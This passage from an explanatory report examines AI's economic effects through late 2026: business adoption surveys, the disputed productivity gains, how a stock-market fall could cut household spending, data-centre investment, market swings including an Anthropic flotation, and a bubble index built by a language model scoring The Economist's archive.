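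Surveys of firms also disagree because they sample different firms. One by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the labour force worked at companies that had adopted AI. John Haltiwanger, an economist who advises the Census Bureau, explained the difference in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). About 90% of American firms have fewer than 20 employees, but they account for only about 20% of employment. When he and his co-authors gave more weight to large firms and to industries that use a lot of AI, the Census data produced adoption rates of 50-70%, close to those in the smaller surveys.

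Ramp, a financial-technology firm, measures AI adoption by tracking what businesses spend instead of using questionnaires. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* called the old official figures implausibly low and put adoption at 46.6%. Ramp's data cover only its customers, which are unlikely to be typical businesses, and miss the use of free tools, so its figures could be too high or too low.

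The Census figures were a reasonable measure of how many American firms used AI to make what they sell. They were less useful for judging whether the data centres would be profitable, because revenue depends on how much customers spend, and a few heavy users can spend more than thousands of light ones. Allen suggests that demand from a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment.

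### The missing productivity boom

In February 2026, The Economist went beyond measuring AI adoption and looked at its effect on productivity. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reported that American productivity grew by about 1.9% in 2025, slightly below the long-run average of 2%. The 2025 figure was an estimate because the official one was not yet out.

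The article then estimated how much of this growth AI could explain. The share of working hours that involved generative AI had risen from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. Studies of real workplaces found that people who used AI became 15-30% more productive. Multiplying this increase by those gains gives 0.24-0.48 percentage points of extra productivity growth, close to the article's range of 0.25-0.5.

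The Economist thought this was "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. One paper it had cited in November found that AI helped weaker workers produce something good enough but led better ones to put in less effort. But the data on hours stop in mid-2025, before the fastest growth in Bick's survey, so the calculation may have missed some of the year's gains.

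Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, was more optimistic. In the Financial Times that month he put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the benefits of AI were starting to appear. Revised statistics had shown that employers added far fewer jobs than first thought while output kept growing, which implied that each worker was producing more.

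Part of the disagreement came from timing. Brynjolfsson wrote before the fourth-quarter GDP figures came out and relied on a forecast of 3.7% annualised growth. The official estimate was only 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown.

It is harder to show that AI caused the gains, as his argument requires. Building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses them. Jason Furman of Harvard University attributed roughly 90% of growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero without the effect of such investment. Tighter immigration policy had also raised average productivity by removing workers from less productive industries such as farming.

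A later review of the evidence by Federal Reserve economists, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also supports The Economist's view. They judged that AI's effect on overall productivity had been small so far and that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate generative AI, but they thought large and lasting effects were likely in the future.

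### Where the gap had narrowed by late 2026

Adoption has improved the most since The Economist's warnings.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census, old question) | 3.7%, September 2023 | about 10%, September 2025 |
| Firms using AI in any business function (Census, new question) | 17.3%, November 2025 | 24.6%, September-October 2026 |
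| Firms with at least 250 employees (Census, new question) | about 30%, February 2026 | 40.7%, October 2026 |
| Businesses paying for AI (Ramp) | 40%, 2025 | more than half, September 2026 |

The 24.6% comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census data. The figures for large firms come from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported Ramp's latest figure. The figure under the new Census question rose by more than seven percentage points in under a year. The change in wording cannot have caused this rise, because the question stayed the same throughout.

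Later figures will be harder to compare with earlier ones because on October 19th 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey to comply with an executive order. The survey still mentions the old name. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9% of firms said they did not know whether they used the technology, up from 10-11% in late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase.

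Businesses also seem to be using AI more heavily. According to The Phuket News, The Economist found that monthly token use worldwide had grown from about 5trn in early 2023 to more than 100trn. Tokens are the units of text that AI models read and write. Token use is a poor guide to revenue, however, because the price of tokens can fall as quickly as their use rises.

Revenue has grown quickly too. Carollo and colleagues found that the companies that make AI models had come to account for a noticeable part of the American software industry's output. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose by more than $15bn in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Annualised, that increase alone exceeds the $50bn in revenue The Economist had counted across all the leading AI firms a year earlier. Not all of the increase comes from AI, though, and some of the AI revenue is circular.

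But spending grew just as fast. The five big cloud companies expected their capex to roughly double in 2026, to $755bn, so AI revenue had to double too to keep the ratio of revenue to capex the same. Alphabet's quarterly capex rose by $27bn, while Google Cloud's revenue rose by a little over half as much. A data centre can bring in revenue for years after the company has paid for it, which makes this gap less alarming. Still, by JPMorgan's ratio of 13 cents to the dollar, 2026's capex alone requires nearly $100bn of additional revenue every year.

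US productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* shows. That is close to both the long-run average and The Economist's estimate for 2025. Productivity grew faster in the third quarter alone, at an annualised rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures fluctuate, so this may not be the start of a boom. Growth in the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6%.

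The history of computers gives reason to expect this gap. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* that Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs found that computers slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years and made a statistically significant contribution only after eight. Each dollar of hardware required at least $1.70 of other investment, such as software and reorganising the business. If AI follows the same path from ChatGPT's release, the gains will appear around 2030 and peak around 2034. Many of the chips that companies bought in 2025 will be obsolete by then, so their owners need customers who will pay for AI well before it shows up in the productivity statistics.

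## What a crash would cost, and how the warnings fared in 2026

If those customers come too late, the owners of AI shares will lose money first. The Economist expects the damage to reach the rest of the economy mainly through American households, which are more exposed to the stockmarket than ever and would spend less if share prices fell. Data-centre construction would also stop adding to economic growth.

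### How falling shares reduce spending

Economists call the link between wealth and spending the wealth effect. A household whose shares have risen can save less of its income and still retire comfortably, so it spends more. If the shares fall, it has to save more. In September 2025 The Economist reported that shares made up about 30% of American households' net worth, compared with 26% in early 2000, at the peak of the dotcom bubble. It cited an estimate from Oxford Economics, a consultancy, that consumer spending rises or falls by about 14 cents for every dollar change in financial wealth.

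Rich households own most of these shares, and their spending had driven much of America's recent growth, which makes the effect harder to predict. They can usually afford to keep spending after a loss, but if they do cut back, few other consumers could make up the difference.

Two months later, The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* estimated that a fall in shares comparable to the dotcom bust would reduce households' net worth by 8%. By "one rule of thumb", they would cut their spending by the equivalent of 1.6% of GDP, enough to push America into a recession because the labour market was already weak. AI-related assets had produced nearly half of the increase in Americans' wealth over the previous year, and households had grown comfortable saving less than they did before the pandemic.

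This second article put shares at 21% of household wealth, compared with 30% in the first. Neither article defines its measure, but the lower figure probably covers only shares that households own directly, while the higher one also includes those they own through pensions and investment funds. The figures for 2000 also suggest that the measures differ. The first article gives 26%, whereas the second says that 21% was about a quarter higher than at the height of the dotcom boom, which implies about 17% then. The gap between 21% and 30% therefore does not mean that households sold shares in the autumn of 2025.

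### From a market fall to lost spending

If shares are 21% of household net worth, they must fall by about 38% to reduce net worth by 8%. In 2025 American households had a net worth of roughly $175trn, and GDP was roughly $30trn. On those figures, households' shares are worth about $37trn, and a 38% fall would erase $14trn. The Economist's 1.6% of GDP is $480bn, so its rule of thumb must be about 3.4 cents for each dollar lost, a quarter of the Oxford Economics figure it had cited in September.

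The table shows the same 38% fall under each assumption.

| Shares as a portion of net worth | Wealth lost | Spending lost at 3.4 cents per dollar | Spending lost at 14 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | $14trn | $480bn (1.6% of GDP) | $2.0trn (6.5% of GDP) |
| 30% | $20trn | $680bn (2.3% of GDP) | $2.8trn (9.3% of GDP) |

The number of cents spent per dollar of wealth matters much more than how one counts the shares. The lower estimate is more credible, because 14 cents looks too high. America's stockmarket had gained $21trn since ChatGPT's release, which at 14 cents would have raised annual spending by $2.9trn, or almost a tenth of GDP. Foreigners own some of the market, but even half that amount is hard to believe.

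A loss of 1.6% of GDP might not cause a recession by itself. An economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% would still grow by 0.4%, and some of the lost spending would have gone on imports anyway. The loss could also be gradual. Technology shares took two and a half years to reach the bottom after March 2000, and a loss of 1.6% over that period is about 0.6% a year. A recession would require knock-on effects, as businesses with fewer customers lay off workers, who then spend less.

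### When data centres stop adding to growth

GDP growth depends on the change in spending, so data centres add to growth only while companies spend more on them than they did the year before. If that spending levels off, even at a record high, it adds nothing to growth. If it falls, it subtracts from growth, even though companies may still be building a lot.

Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth differ widely. The Economist wrote in September 2025 that an IT investment boom had accounted for all of America's growth in the first half of the year, slightly more than Jason Furman's estimate, but its editorial that month put AI's share at 40% over the previous year. The estimates cover different periods and use different definitions of investment, and imports complicate all of them. A company that spends $100m on a data centre, including $60m on Taiwanese chips, adds only $40m to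 American GDP, because statisticians subtract the imports.

The Economist gave these imported chips as a reason to worry more about consumers, whose lower spending it thought would "dwarf" the effect of any drop in AI investment. This was reasonable in 2025, when the capex of the five big cloud companies was about 1.2% of American GDP. If half of it went on imports, even a complete halt would have reduced GDP by only 0.6%. But capex was on course to double in 2026, so a return to the 2025 level would now reduce GDP by the same amount. That is more than a third of the loss The Economist expected from lower consumer spending, and the two losses would probably happen at the same time.

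### How far the damage might spread

The Economist expected a recession that began in the stockmarket to be fairly shallow, like the one after the dotcom crash, when many big economies avoided recession, because the Federal Reserve had room to cut interest rates. It thought a wider financial crisis unlikely because shareholders, not lenders, had financed most of the boom. Companies have borrowed far more since then, which weakens that last reason. The consultancy Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* treats a fall in share prices and a fall made worse by debt as separate scenarios.

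Other countries would suffer through trade and their own holdings. Foreigners had about $18trn of exposure to American shares, so a 38% fall would cost them nearly $7trn. If they cut spending by 3.4 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend about $230bn less, which is small relative to the GDP of the world outside America. The Economist rightly called this a "mini-wealth effect".

The article was more concerned about governments. The rich world's public debt was 110% of its GDP, and a recession would widen deficits by reducing tax receipts and raising welfare spending. Lower interest rates would help, but investors might still demand high yields on long-term bonds from the weakest borrowers. The article doubted that markets would let France or Britain borrow much for stimulus. Investors usually buy dollars in a recession, but the dollar had already fallen 8% that year and America would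 be at the centre of the trouble. Weak American demand would also leave China with more goods to sell elsewhere, which could lead to new trade barriers.

### Share prices after the warnings

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, stood at about 21,700 when The Economist published its first article in September 2025. By October 2026 it had risen by more than a quarter, to a record of roughly 27,600. On November 5th it fell by 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below the record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about how companies would finance AI spending and what it would earn. They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, as Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

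Chipmakers lost more. The PHLX index of chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Taiwan's main share index, the Taiex, fell by a record 3,737.67 points, which The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) attributed to uncertainty over American data-centre policy after the elections. A record in points is less dramatic than it sounds, because the same percentage fall equals more points when an index is high.

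But investors had not given up on AI. On November 19th, two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic sold about $81bn of shares at $83 each. It was the largest flotation on record, and a 17% rise in the share price on the first day valued the company at about $1.75trn, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4th they were about 45% above that price.

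The Nasdaq fell again that day, to 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026). It was still about 11% higher than when The Economist's first warning appeared, so a reader who sold then and held cash would have missed a gain. The wealth effect had not turned sharply negative either. By The Economist's rule of thumb, a 12% fall in the value of all household shares would cut spending by about 0.5% of GDP, but anyone who had owned a typical technology fund since September 2025 still had a gain.

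In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) said he thought the AI bubble had begun to burst. He compared AI shares to the cartoon coyote who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down. He said he was less confident than when he diagnosed America's housing bubble twenty years earlier, because AI is radically new and might not follow historical patterns.

### Why the fall does not settle the question

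The Economist has explained why a correct warning can still be of little use to investors. *How to spot a bubble bursting* recalls that the investors Ray Dalio and Peter Lynch gave warnings in 1995, and Howard Marks in 1996. The Nasdaq rose by nearly 1,100% between 1995 and March 2000, then lost more than 80%. (These figures appear to describe the Nasdaq 100, which contains the exchange's largest companies, because the broader Composite rose and fell less.) George Soros bet on a fall too early, which by 1999 had cost his main fund $700m, plus billions more in withdrawals.

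The article describes the early sceptics as right "eventually", but that gives too much credit to those who gave warnings in 1995. An investment of $100 that rises by 1,100% grows to $1,200, and an 80% loss then reduces it to $240. Someone who ignored the 1995 warnings and held on through the entire crash could still have roughly doubled their money. The fact that shares were far too expensive in 2000 does not mean they were too expensive in 1995.

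High valuations are of some use in predicting long-run returns. The Economist compared the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average earnings over the previous ten years, with investors' later returns. When the ratio was high, returns over the next decade were usually poor, but there was no relationship between the ratio and returns over one year. The ratio had reached dotcom levels by late 2025, which is a reason to expect weak returns by 2035 but is almost no help in predicting returns in 2026.

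Prices rise in every bubble until it bursts, so a rise cannot rule one out, and a 12% fall does not prove there was one. A price is too high only if it exceeds the asset's intrinsic value, meaning what its future profits are worth today, and the St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) warns that this can be hard to tell. Many of those profits are years away, so a small change in expectations can change intrinsic value a lot. In a simple model, a share that pays $1 next year is worth $1 divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect. If they require 10% and expect growth of 6%, the share is worth $25. If they cut their growth forecast to 5.5%, it is worth $22.22, or 11% less. An election that makes data centres harder to build could justify such a cut even if the earlier forecast was rational.

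William Goetzmann, Otto Manninen and James Tyler define a bubble as a large boom followed by a crash that reverses the gains, which avoids having to judge intrinsic value. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?*, they studied American shares from 1792 to 2024 and found that such bubbles were extremely rare. Booms did not reliably predict crashes, but they did predict larger swings afterwards, both up and down. Anthropic's shares fit this finding well in the autumn of 2026, when they fell below their offer price and then rose far above it within about two weeks. By the same definition, AI was not yet a bubble in early December, because the fall had reversed only a little more than half of the Nasdaq's gain since September 2025, and the boom had begun almost three years before then.

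Goetzmann and his colleagues looked at entire industries and the whole market, where losses at a few firms are less visible. The study of 51 innovations, which found bubbles in 37 cases, looked at the companies behind each innovation. This difference may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. AI now accounts for so much of the American market that both comparisons are relevant.

### A bubble index from The Economist's archive

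In November 2026, Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of the University of Cambridge published an attempt to measure bubbles by analysing what journalists write about them. They built their index from 170 years of The Economist's articles. The business school's announcement, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), put the probability of an AI bubble at 97%.

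In *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, Wilkins (2026) reports that the researchers used a large language model to examine about 796,000 articles, of which about 468,000 discussed financial markets in some depth. The language model scored these for signs of a bubble, such as particular financial indicators and the intensity of speculative stories, and three statistical models then weighted the scores in different ways. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) adds that the study covered 22 bubbles in ten countries, including the railway mania of the 1840s.

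Only one of the three models, a dynamic factor model, put the probability of an AI bubble at 97% for September 2026. This type of model looks for a common movement behind many separate indicators. The same model gave 92% at the dotcom peak in 2000, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026). The other two models put the probability at about 40%, which is high by historical standards but still below even odds.

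Reports of the study also disagree about what its 94% figure for the dotcom period means. Wilkins presents it as the probability of a bubble before the crash. Techkoll says it comes from a test in which the index was higher during the dotcom bubble than in a normal month in 94% of comparisons. Techkoll's version is more likely, because it also gives a result of 74% for bubbles in general, and Sputnik reports a separate probability for 2000. Guessing would score 50% on this test, so the index distinguishes the dotcom bubble from normal months very well but is much less reliable for other bubbles.

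The study found that financial journalists constantly "cry wolf". According to the Financial Times column quoted by Roush (2026) in *Business journalists and bubbles*, their articles implied on average a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, around four times the historical frequency, and the implied chance never fell below 12%. Sputnik gives the historical frequency as 5.7%.

Grotteria sets aside the usual level of alarm and asks whether journalists "are warning louder than usual". He thinks they are. Sputnik reports that a crash followed whenever the index rose above 40-50%, but there have been few such episodes, and the researchers knew how each had ended. The Intellectualist (2026) notes in *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* that none of the probabilities measures the chance of an imminent crash. The business school's advice to expect a "major market collapse"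 is stronger than those probabilities support.

The index cannot independently confirm The Economist's warnings, because its measure of a bubble is derived from the magazine's own coverage. The study's archive ends in 2013, and the researchers extended the index to September 2026. If the extension relies on recent articles in The Economist, a high reading partly reflects the magazine's own worries about AI. If it relies on other data, the problem is smaller, but the index is still only useful if The Economist's past coverage is a good guide to bubbles. The training text of language models also includes accounts of the crash of 2000, so a model may find more signs of danger in an article from 1999 than a reader would have at the time. That would make the index look better at spotting past bubbles than it would have been in practice.
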